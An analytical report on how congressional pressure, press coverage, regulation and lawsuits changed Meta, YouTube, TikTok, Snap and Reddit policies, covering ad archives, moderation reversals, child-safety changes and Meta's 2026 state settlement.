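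California then passed a similar law. In 2022 NetChoice, a trade group to which all four companies belong, sued to block it on First Amendment grounds. Wood calls this potentially contradictory. It may not be, since a company can accept a rule in Britain and still think that an American version violates the Constitution, and a trade group does not speak for every member on every lawsuit. But the lawsuit does suggest giving the word "voluntarily" limited weight. TikTok had to make many of these changes for British users anyway, and it could still withdraw them in America.

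Written questions produced more useful answers than speeches did. After the January 2024 hearing with five technology chief executives, senators asked how many children were using parental controls. Snap replied that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18, or 0.67%, were using them. TikTok refused to give a figure, citing commercial confidentiality. According to Wood, the companies offered little evidence that their protections worked.

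Outsiders without a legislature's authority learn even less. When Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed for children, only eight replied, and they gave limited information.

Internal documents can be more candid about how companies respond to pressure. At Meta's trial in Oakland in August 2026, lawyers for the states showed the jury a document about responding to regulators, according to MLex (2026). It reads "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine" and says that the company sometimes complies "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Francesco Fogu, the Instagram design director named as the document's lead author, testified that he could not remember writing it.

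### What exposure did to research inside Meta

Snap's answer gave its critics an embarrassing statistic, while TikTok refused and suffered very little harm. Exposure can therefore lead companies to share less or to avoid collecting damaging evidence.

Consider a hypothetical study of teenage users that costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious harm. If the company leaves the harm unfixed, proof that it knew adds $50 million to its expected court losses. The study's average cost is then $11 million, which is the original $1 million plus 20% of $50 million. A company that intends to fix whatever it finds avoids the extra cost, so exposure mostly discourages research by companies that might not act on it. Evidence from Meta suggests that its lawyers were considering a similar problem.

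The Oakland jury saw a chat from 7 July 2023 among members of Instagram's wellbeing team. They were preparing a presentation for Mosseri and Max Eulenstein, Instagram's head of product, when company lawyers began editing the slides. According to MLex, the lawyers replaced a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media with one that they "care deeply" about it. The lawyers also removed figures suggesting that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity at about 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times.

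One team member guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She also pasted in an in-house lawyer's instruction that slides for Eulenstein or anyone more senior should contain "no litigation exposure risk". Another colleague thought the purpose was "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the *Wall Street Journal* series based on Frances Haugen's documents.

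Mosseri testified that this was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Fogu, who took part in the chat, said the team had put the removed material later in the presentation. He added that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, which he called an even better way to protect teenagers.

If Fogu is right, the editing did little damage in this case. But at the time, he wrote that the lawyers' changes "could change the outcome of the discussions". Exposure is supposed to make executives act on bad news, so it would be worrying if fear of exposure kept that news from them.

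Legislators were not the main cause of the lawyers' caution. By July 2023 the states' investigation was well advanced, and the states sued within months. The chat mentions litigation and a leak to the press but not Congress. But a parliamentary inquiry that publishes internal papers, as the British one did, gives a company the same reason to write less down.

In September 2025, four current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on its virtual-reality products, the *Washington Post* reported. They alleged that Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures became public. The new guidance suggested involving lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect the research, and avoiding words such as "illegal" in the findings.

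One of them, Jason Sattizahn, also said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality.

Meta said the claims relied on a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. Meta said of the deleted interview that privacy rules require companies to delete data about children under 13 if they collect it without a parent's consent.

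The 180 studies are good evidence that Meta did not stop doing this research, but they don't show whether lawyers shaped what researchers could study and how they described the results, as alleged. The number of proposals Meta rejected, and drafts from before and after legal review, would help to assess that allegation.

Involving lawyers also does not reliably keep research secret. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers released the full 2023 chat during Fogu's testimony, overruling a magistrate judge who had let Meta redact parts of it. She decided that the lawyers had been giving business advice, which privilege does not protect. In a separate case, Washington, D.C.'s highest court refused to overturn orders that Meta disclose certain communications about its research on young users, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

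Court rulings like these make research harder to hide, but they could also make companies more reluctant to do it. Giving outside researchers the data would reduce that problem, since a company could no longer avoid the findings by not doing the research. Wood recommends that Britain require platforms to give child-safety researchers access to data, as the European Union's Digital Services Act already does for some research.

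## Content moderation when the pressure changed direction

Content moderation means deciding which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people. It is a good test of whether concessions to legislators last, because legislators' demands reversed. From 2017 to 2021 they mostly wanted platforms to act against more material, such as Russian propaganda and false claims about vaccines. From 2023 the new Republican majority in the House wanted them to act against less, though Thune had accused Facebook of suppressing conservative stories as early as 2016.

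### The Honest Ads Act and the advertising archives

In 2017 Facebook disclosed that it had found more than 3,000 advertisements linked to Russia, which an estimated 10 million people saw before and after the 2016 presidential election. Federal rules already required television and radio stations to publish details of the political advertisements they aired, but websites had no such duty. On 19 October, Democrats Mark Warner and Amy Klobuchar and Republican John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act in the Senate, which would have made platforms keep public files of election advertisements (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Klobuchar, McCain Introduce Legislation to Improve National Security*, 2017).

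Eight days later, and four days before its first hearing on Russian interference, Facebook promised to verify the buyers of federal election advertisements and to build a searchable public archive with up to four years of data. The reporters behind WHYY's *Facebook vows more transparency over political ads* thought the company was probably trying to head off the bill. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing on 1 November, the Democrat Dianne Feinstein told the companies' lawyers to deal with the misuse of their platforms, adding "Or we will", as reported by Nusca (2017), in *‘We are not going to go away.’*

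The same pattern returned in spring 2018. On 6 April, Facebook announced that it would endorse the bill and follow its disclosure requirements without waiting for it to pass. Three days later, the two senators asked Google and Twitter to do the same, according to the Offices of Sens. Warner and Klobuchar (2018). Twitter endorsed the bill the next day, as Mark Zuckerberg began two days of testimony, according to the Associated Press' *Twitter backs bill to make political ads online more transparent* (2018).

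Facebook opened its archive on 24 May 2018. The archive covered advertisements about political issues as well as candidates, and would keep them for seven years instead of four. In Facebook's *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads* (2018), Katie Harbath of the company's policy team told reporters that her colleagues had looked first to "current and proposed laws". They found the legal definition, which covered any issue of national importance, too broad to enforce, so they drew up a list of 20 issues.

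Congress never passed the bill. Klobuchar reintroduced it in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and each time it went to the Senate Rules Committee and no further, according to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.1989 in Other Congresses*. Axios' *Meta to start removing expired ads from political ad archive* (2025) says the bill came close to passing, but that is hard to reconcile with this history.

Axios credits the bill with pushing Meta, Google, Snap and others to build archives. The case for this is strong because Facebook made its promises just before hearings and partly modelled its rules on the bill. But Facebook also faced other pressures. It had already promised in September 2017 to show who paid for political advertisements, a month before the senators introduced the bill, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke two months before the archive opened. Facebook also gave up little by endorsing the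 bill in April, when it was already building much of what the bill required.

The archive was a deep change because it covered every political advertiser, but it addressed a small part of the original problem. Facebook estimated that 10 million people saw the Russian advertisements, while as many as 126 million may have seen content from Russian operatives. Axios notes that the archive reveals more about candidates' tactics than about Meta's technology. In 2024, for instance, it showed that Kamala Harris's campaign was running pro-Israel advertisements in Pennsylvania and advertisements about the devastation of Gaza in Michigan.

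### Rules on elections and health

The rules on false claims had a weaker connection to Congress. Facebook began its fact-checking programme in December 2016, before the Russia hearings. Independent organisations rated posts, and Facebook reduced the reach of those rated false. Schiff's 2019 letter probably sped up some changes on vaccines, but the largest expansion came with the pandemic and the 2020 election.

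YouTube adopted rules against COVID-19 and election misinformation while Donald Trump was president and Republicans controlled the Senate, so a Democratic administration can't have caused them, though it may have affected how YouTube later enforced them. YouTube began removing COVID-19 misinformation in February 2020 and had removed about 200,000 videos by October, when it extended the rules to claims about vaccines. These dates come from employees' testimony quoted in Raskin (2025), a letter to YouTube from Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. In December 2020 YouTube also banned videos alleging that widespread fraud had changed the result of the presidential election.

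### The House Judiciary Committee's investigation

Republicans won the House in the 2022 elections, and Jim Jordan became chair of the Judiciary Committee. On 15 February 2023, the committee subpoenaed Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube, to find out whether the executive branch had coerced or colluded with technology companies to censor Americans. A year later, according to the House Judiciary Committee (2024), it extended the inquiry to Google's Gemini chatbot after reports that the White House might have influenced the chatbot's development.

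On 26 August 2024 Zuckerberg gave Jordan some of what he was looking for. He wrote that senior Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured our team for months to censor certain COVID-19 content", a passage that the Republican representative Mace (2024) quoted to the White House when demanding that such pressure stop. Zuckerberg called the pressure wrong but said the decisions to remove posts had ultimately been Meta's own (DW, *Zuckerberg*, 2024). He also vowed to push back if it happened again (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to 'censor' some COVID-19 content*).

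In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and replace it with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections to posts. The switch took effect in April. Meta publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with one another both find it helpful.

The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Alphabet again in March 2025 (Goba, 2025, *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*). On 23 September, the company's lawyers replied that Biden officials had pressed it to act against content that broke none of its rules, and called that pressure "unacceptable and wrong". They also promised "an opportunity for all creators to rejoin" YouTube if it had banned them under COVID-19 or election rules that no longer applied (quoted by Fox News). Those who might benefit included Steve Bannon and Dan Bongino, then deputy director of the FBI.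 The committee announced that the promise was "thanks to the oversight of Chairman Jim Jordan".

YouTube conceded less than it seems. It had dropped its election-fraud rule in June 2023 and its COVID-19 rules in December 2024, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so it was only offering a way back to people who had broken rules it no longer had. An opportunity to rejoin also doesn't guarantee the return of an old channel. Jordan also announced that YouTube would never use fact-checkers to police speech, but *Speech, Coercion, and the Myth of the Censorship Regime* (DiResta, 2025) points out that YouTube had not employed any, so the promise changed almost nothing.

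### What survived

| Measure | Before | After | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's US archive of political advertisements | Opened in 2018 | Has deleted advertisements after seven years since May 2025 | Kept |
| Meta's ban on new US political advertisements in the last week of a campaign | In force | No change | Kept |
| Meta's ban on false information about when, where and how to vote | In force | No change | Kept |
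| Meta's EU archive | Opened in 2019 | No new advertisements since October 2025; less detail on old ones | Weakened |
| Google's EU archive | Public | Deleted in October 2025 | Dropped |
| Meta's US fact-checking | Independent organisations rated posts | Replaced by Community Notes in April 2025 | Dropped |
| Meta's fact-checking in Spanish-speaking Latin America | Independent organisations rated posts | Community Notes on trial since September 2026 | Kept for now |
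| YouTube's rule on claims of fraud in the 2020 election | Removed such videos | Ended in June 2023 | Dropped |
| YouTube's COVID-19 rules | Removed such videos | Ended in December 2024 | Dropped |
| YouTube's bans on people who repeatedly broke those rules | Permanent | Promised a way back in September 2025 | Weakened |

The American archive now holds more than 18 million entries, according to Meta (2026). Entries stay for only seven years, so advertisements from the 2018 elections have been disappearing. Other countries' archives start losing entries in the order in which Meta opened them, and the limit will apply everywhere by 2029, according to Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library*. Meta announced the limit in 2018, so it hasn't broken a promise, but historians will lose the record unless someone else has copied it.

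Community Notes reaches many people but seems to miss many of the posts that fact-checkers would have chosen. Meta told Alexios Mantzarlis, a journalist who covers digital deception, that it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its old fact-checking programme. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), Mantzarlis looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% of debunked posts on X, where Community Notes is older. But X's notes also missed 93.1% of the false claims that the rating company NewsGuard checked about the 2026 midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

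Mantzarlis later collected 6,519 notes that Meta had published in the month before those elections. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*). But volunteers could correct politicians' posts, which Meta had not let its professional fact-checkers do.

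Republicans who wanted fewer removals got only part of what they asked for. In 2026 Meta wrongly took down an Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, and restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, said the company still had work to do on its 2025 pledge of more speech and fewer mistakes.

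### Why the archives outlasted the rules

A company can publish both parties' advertisements in an archive without deciding who is right, and each party can use the archive to watch the other. The bill behind it had sponsors from both parties, and a Republican chaired the Senate committee that held the November 2017 hearing. When control of the House changed in 2019 and 2023, the new majority had no reason to attack the archive. A rule against false claims of election fraud, by contrast, mostly restricted one party's supporters, and that party was bound to hold power again.

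Congress could also plausibly require the archive. The First Amendment leaves legislators little room to order a platform to remove false but lawful speech, so there was no misinformation bill whose rules a company could adopt in advance. Critics could threaten to change Section 230, but that change would not have specified how YouTube should handle a video on vaccines. In terms of the earlier inequality, keeping the misinformation rules did little to lower the chance of any particular law.

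Much of the work on an archive also comes at the start, when a company has to verify advertisers and teach its software to recognise political advertisements, while a misinformation rule needs new judgements every day, and each one can anger a user and attract press coverage. Some of the rules were also no longer needed. A platform doesn't need a policy on the 2020 election result forever, so YouTube might have dropped its rule eventually without any pressure.

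Events in Europe suggest that cost matters more to platforms than goodwill. In October 2025 an EU regulation took effect that required more disclosure about political advertisements and restricted how platforms could target them. Meta and Google called it unworkable and stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU. Google then deleted its entire archive of past EU advertisements without warning, and Meta removed details about targeting and daily spending, according to Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for. The EU planned its own public database, but not before April 2026, leaving a gap of at least six months, according to the research programme AlgoSoc.

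The voluntary archives had worked better than the regulation that followed, which is a partly fair argument against binding laws. But the regulation went well beyond archives, and Google didn't have to erase its old records to stop selling new advertisements. A company can delete its American archive just as easily, because no federal law requires it to keep one.

### Did Congress cause the reversals?

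The timing makes it hard to give Jordan's committee most of the credit. He had been chair for two years when Meta announced the end of fact-checking, and his powers did not change that month. But Trump had won the election in November 2024. YouTube dropped its COVID-19 rules that December, and Meta made its announcement in January. The election therefore explains the cluster of changes better than the subpoenas do. It cannot explain why YouTube dropped its election-fraud rule in June 2023, when Joe Biden was president. That change came four months after Jordan's first subpoena, so the committee may have contributed.

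Pressure from the new administration is difficult to separate from the election itself. The executive branch was suing both companies over their alleged monopolies, and it could settle those cases or press them harder. Trump had also sued both companies over the suspension of his accounts. Meta agreed to pay $25 million three weeks after it announced the end of fact-checking, and YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million within a week of the letter to Jordan. DiResta thinks YouTube could have won. According to Raskin, $22 million of YouTube's payment went towards a new White House ballroom. A House chair had no obvious way to make the companies pay these settlements, so it is reasonable to infer that they were also trying to please the president when they made their other concessions, though neither has admitted it.

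Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 probably influenced the form of Meta's change more than its timing. Twitter made Community Notes widely available soon afterwards, and Meta borrowed the name and the basic method. Musk also showed that a large platform could cut moderation and stay in business. But if his example had been enough by itself, Meta could have followed it in 2023.

Saving money was probably not Meta's main reason for ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, because it kept fact-checkers elsewhere and waited until September 2026 to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Cost is still a plausible motive, since volunteers are cheaper than professional fact-checkers. Meta is also automating more of its moderation, even after blaming its systems for the election-season errors (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*).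 Cost may matter more outside the United States than it did in the original decision, since Meta now hopes to make notes its standard method (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*).

Pressure from advertisers is a better explanation for the first period than for the second. Most advertisers dislike appearing beside conspiracy theories, so they gave platforms a reason to adopt the rules and little reason to abandon them. X lost many advertisers after Musk's takeover, which should have made Meta more cautious about abandoning its rules.

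The companies may have changed their minds, or returned to what they had always believed. In September 2025, Alphabet's lawyers wrote that YouTube would defend free expression "no matter the political atmosphere", according to the Associated Press. But that promise risked little and was made in response to a subpoena, so it is weak evidence of conviction. The June 2023 decision is better evidence, because it irritated the party in the White House.

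The most likely explanation is that executives had grown tired of rules that drew constant criticism, and Trump's victory made it safer to drop them. The committee probably mattered most in September 2025, when its subpoena gave Alphabet a deadline to respond and an audience for its response.

### Which period was the abuse?

Republicans say the abuse took place under Biden. At a Senate hearing in October 2025, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Shut Your App* (2026), Eric Schmitt said Biden's officials had built "one of the largest censorship operations in American history" by secretly bullying platforms. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, said officials got the journalist Alex Berenson removed from Twitter for challenging their account of COVID-19. Zuckerberg's letter and Alphabet's support the claim that officials applied pressure.

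Democrats say the abuse is happening now. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that persuading companies to enforce their own rules is different from threatening them. As an example of a threat, she cited a warning to ABC from Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, that the network could act against the comedian Jimmy Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours. Cruz had also criticised Carr.

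Raskin called Alphabet's letter a "coerced confession" that contradicted the testimony of 20 Alphabet employees, none of whom had described coercion. This is a good point against Jordan, but the letter and the testimony conflict less than Raskin suggests. Alphabet's lawyers wrote that officials had pressed the company and that it had kept making its own decisions, while employees said nobody had coerced them. These accounts can both be true, and DiResta reads them as consistent. Several of the answers Raskin quotes are also versions of "not that I can recall", and employees have their own reasons to deny that the White House swayed them.

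DiResta isn't a neutral observer either. She worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that Jordan's committee investigated and Trump allies sued. Her strongest evidence is that when Stanford and its partners sent platforms about 4,700 flagged links around the 2020 election and the pandemic, the companies ignored 65% and mostly just labelled the rest.

Platforms appear to have given way at least once under Biden, since Facebook removed prominent anti-vaccine material in August 2021 while the White House was publicly demanding it. But Schmitt's case overstates the government's influence. His list of censorship includes the platforms' suppression of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which happened while Trump was president, so companies were evidently making some of these decisions themselves. The Supreme Court did not settle the matter in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024)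 because it found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

### When the gavel changes hands

Alphabet treated legislators quite differently depending on their power. It gave Jordan, who had a subpoena, a statement he could celebrate. In August 2025 Elizabeth Warren and three other senators, none of whom could issue a subpoena alone, asked it about a possible settlement with Trump. Google (2025) replied on 17 September by stressing its responsibility to comply with the law. The settlement became public twelve days later, and the senators had to write again.

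A moderation rule's political advantage lasts only as long as the majority that supports it. Suppose a rule saves a platform $20 million a year in political trouble when its supporters control the House, and causes $20 million of trouble a year when its opponents do. If each party holds the House half the time, the rule has no political value on average, and the company will keep it only for other reasons. An archive that saves $2 million a year under one party and causes no trouble under the other is worth $1 million a year on average, so the company will keep it if it costs less than that to run. The company might instead change its rules after each election, which is close to what Meta and YouTube did between 2020 and 2025.

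A chair who wants a lasting change should therefore ask for something the other party can accept, even if it is less than the chair's own supporters want. Jordan's gains fall as far short of this standard as the earlier misinformation rules did. Democrats won back the House in November 2026 (CBS News, *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, 2026), and Raskin has asked his colleagues to make him chair of the Judiciary Committee (Zimmermann, *Raskin asks colleagues to back him for House Judiciary Committee chairman*, 2026).

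In October 2025 Raskin asked YouTube for its internal messages about the settlement and its changes to moderation, along with any promises or threats it had received over the letter to Jordan. He was in the minority and could not compel an answer. As chair he could subpoena the same documents. They would be much better evidence of why YouTube changed its rules than either party has now. He could also use the subpoena to press YouTube to remove more content again, though YouTube would have good reason to expect that change to last only until the next Republican majority.

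## How pressure compares with laws and lawsuits

Every case so far involved several pressures at once, and no single case can show which of them usually matters most. Statistics on many changes can separate these pressures a little better, but the best ones measure press coverage and regulation, not letters or hearings.

### Critical coverage and rule changes

Political communication researchers counted 252 substantial changes to the published rules of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube between 2007 and early 2021. Facebook made 126 of them, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36. The researchers also collected articles from 26 American and British news outlets and kept 19,560 that named one of the platforms in the headline and covered it as a company. They trained software to recognise criticism, and it matched human judgements about 80% of the time. It classed about a third of the articles as critical, most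 of them about Facebook.

The researchers assumed that pressure builds up, so in their model each critical article adds to a running total that resets to zero when the platform changes its rules. They then tested whether a platform with a higher total was more likely to make its next change soon, allowing it a week to react.

The result is a hazard ratio, the factor by which an influence multiplies the chance that something happens in a given week if it has not happened yet. The ratio for critical coverage was 1.06, so each extra unit of coverage went with a 6% higher chance that a platform would change its rules that week. These increases compound, so with ten extra units a 2% chance would become about 3.6% (2% × 1.06¹⁰).

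This example unrealistically holds everything else constant. Critical articles also add to total coverage, which had a ratio of 0.98 in the model. If one article counts as one unit in both measures, ten critical articles also multiply the chance by 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The combined factor is about 1.46, which raises the 2% chance to only 2.9%.

The link was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous rule change and had disappeared by about 32 weeks. The figure of 1.06 is therefore an average of a link that weakened over time.

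By contrast, each additional unit of news about regulatory action against a platform was associated with a 13% lower chance of a rule change (a ratio of 0.87). This fits poorly with the idea that companies change their rules mainly to avoid regulation. Perhaps a company waits to learn what a regulator wants before changing its rules, or its lawyers advise against changes during a case. The measure may also pick up regulation too late. Once a regulator has acted, a concession can no longer prevent the action, so Δp is close to zero. The study did not test these explanations.

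Platforms were also less likely to make a change when a competitor had recently made one (0.68). Twitter banned political advertising in October 2019, just after Mark Zuckerberg had defended Facebook's policy of not fact-checking politicians' advertisements. Facebook paused political advertisements a year later, after the polls closed, and lifted the pause in March 2021.

The researchers acknowledge that none of this shows criticism causes rule changes. They found no sign that rule changes led to more criticism over the following four weeks, but a scandal can produce both criticism and rule changes. After Cambridge Analytica, for example, Facebook had legal reasons to rewrite its privacy policy regardless of the press coverage.

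The study also did not classify the changes by content, so it counted a looser rule the same as a stricter one. It covered only terms of service, privacy policies and, for Facebook and Twitter, community guidelines. It therefore excluded YouTube's rules on election fraud and COVID-19, and it would not have counted a new default setting that required no change to those documents.

### Which Reddit communities got banned

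Habib and Nithyanand (2021), in *Reddit and the Fourth Estate*, studied enforcement instead of rules. Between January 2015 and April 2020, Reddit banned or restricted 120 of its user-run discussion communities for breaking its rule against hate and harassment. The researchers measured each community's toxicity as the share of its posts and comments that Google's Perspective software labelled toxic. They measured media pressure as the share of its press mentions that were negative, adjusted so that a lone hostile article counted for little.

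Researchers matched 120 communities that Reddit had banned or restricted with 120 equally toxic ones it had left alone. Media pressure averaged 5.6% for the first group and 1.9% for the second. In a statistical model, a one-point rise in either toxicity or media pressure raised the odds of a ban or restriction by 4%.

Reporters are more likely to write about a toxic community than a pleasant one. To separate the effects of toxicity and press coverage, the researchers split the link between toxicity and bans in Reddit's 3,000 busiest communities into a direct part and a part that ran through press coverage. The second part was about three times as large, which suggests that Reddit often tolerated toxic communities until reporters noticed them.

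However, only 43 of the 120 communities had received any media attention before Reddit acted, so articles naming the other 77 cannot have triggered its action against them. Even where coverage came first, reporters and Reddit's staff may have reacted to the same outrage. For example, both might find out about a community that organises harassment in polite terms, which software that looks for abusive language could miss.

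Waiting for press attention before banning a community was harmful because the attention increased the problematic activity linked to it. Bans that followed press attention still worked about as well as other bans. In 2011, before the period studied, Reddit closed a forum for provocative pictures of minors after CNN criticised it, but left similar forums open.

Both studies support the role of R, the losses a company can avoid without any change in the law, in the earlier inequality. They provide less evidence about legislators. A hearing is partly a way to get a company into the news, so some of its effect may come from publicity. If so, a letter that gets no press coverage should have much less effect than one that does, but neither study included letters.

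### Counting changes under a British code

Laws are easier to study than informal pressure in one respect, because they take effect on a known date. Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes meant to protect children's privacy or safety. He found 128 between 2017 and early 2024, of which Meta announced 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. He classed 63 as defaults, which included permanent design features as well as settings; 37 as tools that users or parents had to switch on; 21 as information, such as clearer privacy notices; and 7 as improved support, such as ways to report abuse.

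The companies made 42 of these changes in 2021, more than in any other year. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which calls for high-privacy defaults, took full effect that September. Of the 42 changes, 25 (60%) were defaults, compared with 44% in the other years combined.

The content of the changes also suggests that the code influenced them. Until 2020 the companies had mostly offered tools, but in 2021 they moved towards what the code required. European law had a similar effect on advertising. By 2021 or soon afterwards, all four companies had restricted adverts that targeted children using their personal profiles. By the time of Wood's report all four had banned these adverts, which the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits.

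But 2021 also brought the Instagram Kids backlash, Frances Haugen's leak and the Senate hearings on teen safety, and an annual count can't separate their effects from the code's. The first of those hearings was on 30 September, so the hearings didn't cause the defaults introduced that summer, though the backlash might have contributed. Changes made in the autumn could have resulted from the code or from the backlash, leak or hearings.

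Comparing countries would be a better test. If a company introduced a protection for children only in Britain, the code would be the obvious explanation, while a worldwide change would be harder to attribute to it. Wood recommends that companies state which countries each change covers.

### Why a count is weak evidence

The announcements Wood collected contain only five references to legislation, none of them to the British code. Companies have little reason to credit a law for a change, because doing so would encourage legislators to pass more laws. His case that the code influenced companies therefore rests on timing and on how closely the changes match its requirements.

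His total also depends on what companies chose to announce. His team heard of changes, some of them major, that companies had never made public. Meta had the highest count partly because it was the only company to publish a timeline of its measures. The count also does not reflect the size of a change. Announcing four minor parental controls would add four to the total, while making every child's account private would add one.

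Most importantly, the count does not measure benefit, as Wood acknowledges. More than half the Instagram features in two later audits were broken, missing or easy to get around, yet each could have counted as a change when Meta announced it. Wood was a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator that wrote the code, so he isn't a neutral judge of the code's success. His 2026 findings were less favourable to regulation.

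That follow-up, 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), covered a much wider group of platforms, including games and AI chatbots.

| | 2017 to early 2024 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the count | Four companies | 70 platforms |
| Changes found | 128 | 108 |
| Replies to requests for information | 8 of 50 companies | 5 platforms |
| Most common change at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap | Defaults | Optional tools, led by parental controls |

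The totals in the table are not comparable. Wood chose the first four companies because children used them heavily and they had made many announcements, while the second total includes many smaller services.

The four largest companies have shifted towards tools, but LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026) notes that there is little independently audited evidence on whether these tools work or how many people use them. The low use of Instagram's parental controls and break reminder gives good reason for doubt.

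Companies may make fewer announcements about safer defaults without having removed any protections. Suppose a platform has ten settings that it could make safer by default, and it changes eight in 2021. Only two remain, so most of its later announcements will be about something else, even if all eight defaults stay in place. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, gives this as one possible explanation. Another is that companies now favour measures that are easy to announce and hard to verify. To tell which is right, researchers would have to check every year which of the old defaults still exist.

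### Laws can also produce empty compliance

Britain's Online Safety Act shows that a binding law doesn't remove these problems. A platform that follows Ofcom's codes counts as having met the underlying safety duty. Posos Devrani wants to abolish this "safe harbour" because it gives companies little reason to do more than the codes require. But companies need to know what the law expects of them, and a vaguer duty might do more to cause disputes than to protect people.

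The Act's duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, and age checks are among their most visible results. Wood found that 46 of the 70 platforms used at least one method of checking age, though 11 relied only on users declaring their own age. Posos Devrani cites an early study by Internet Matters, a child-safety organisation, in which almost half of children considered the checks easy to bypass, about a third said they had done so, and more than a quarter of parents had let their children bypass them.

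Children's exposure to harmful content also remained high after the duties began, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. The law was still new, so this is weak evidence that it has failed. Enforcement may matter more than the law's wording. LSE reports that regulators were becoming more active in 2026, but that Wood's research had found no evidence yet of a broader change in company strategy.

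### The 2026 verdicts and Meta's settlement

In the United States, where Congress has not passed a comparable law, the largest changes of 2026 came through the courts. New Mexico won a verdict of up to $375 million against Meta, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The state had accused the company of creating a "breeding ground" for predators and hiding what it knew about the risks to children. Meta said it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said he would also ask the court to order changes to Meta's products, which the civil penalties did not require.

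Jurors in Los Angeles also found against Meta and YouTube in a lawsuit over harm to one young user. Such cases can be expensive for the companies if thousands follow, but damages awarded to one person do not in themselves change the product for other users.

The states' case in Oakland went further, and Meta settled on 26 August 2026 after just over a week of trial. News reports differed on the number of states and the sum. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, counted 47 states, while Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, wrote of "four dozen". The Associated Press later put the sum at as much as $18 billion.

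The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) names 51 jurisdictions: 47 states (all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas), the District of Columbia and three territories. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion, while PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts it at $17.2 billion, based on the settlement's exhibits. Meta will therefore pay at most a little over $17 billion over ten years. California expects to receive between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, depending on terms whose outcome is not yet known.

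The settlement also requires these changes for users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram:

- a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours
- no counts of likes and reactions, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts
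- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

These requirements go further than the defaults Meta introduced with Teen Accounts in 2024, which let teenagers dismiss the time reminder. California describes a ban on like counts, while PPC Land says Meta must hide them by default, which would be weaker if users can turn them back on.

Meta must also do more to detect users who are under 18 and remove those under 13. Without better detection, a two-hour limit would not apply to a 14-year-old whose account says she is 25.

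### A condition about rivals

If other social media platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The condition is meant to address free-riding. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a company that faces a strict limit alone may lose users without any reduction in the time teenagers spend online.

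On the day of the settlement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, describing them as a "new industry standard", even though Meta's own limits would tighten if they agreed. Perhaps Meta fears losing teenagers to its rivals more than losing another hour of their time. It may also have wanted to shift attention from the settlement to its rivals, and it risked little if it expected them to refuse.

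### Paying the fine or changing the product

A penalty does not guarantee a change in conduct, because a company may find it cheaper to risk the fine. The Oakland jury saw an internal Meta remark about sometimes accepting a fine, which can reflect this calculation. Suppose a rule costs a platform $40 million a year to follow. If the regulator has a 25% chance of catching a breach each year and would fine the company $100 million, the expected fine is $25 million a year, so a company that cares only about money will ignore the rule.

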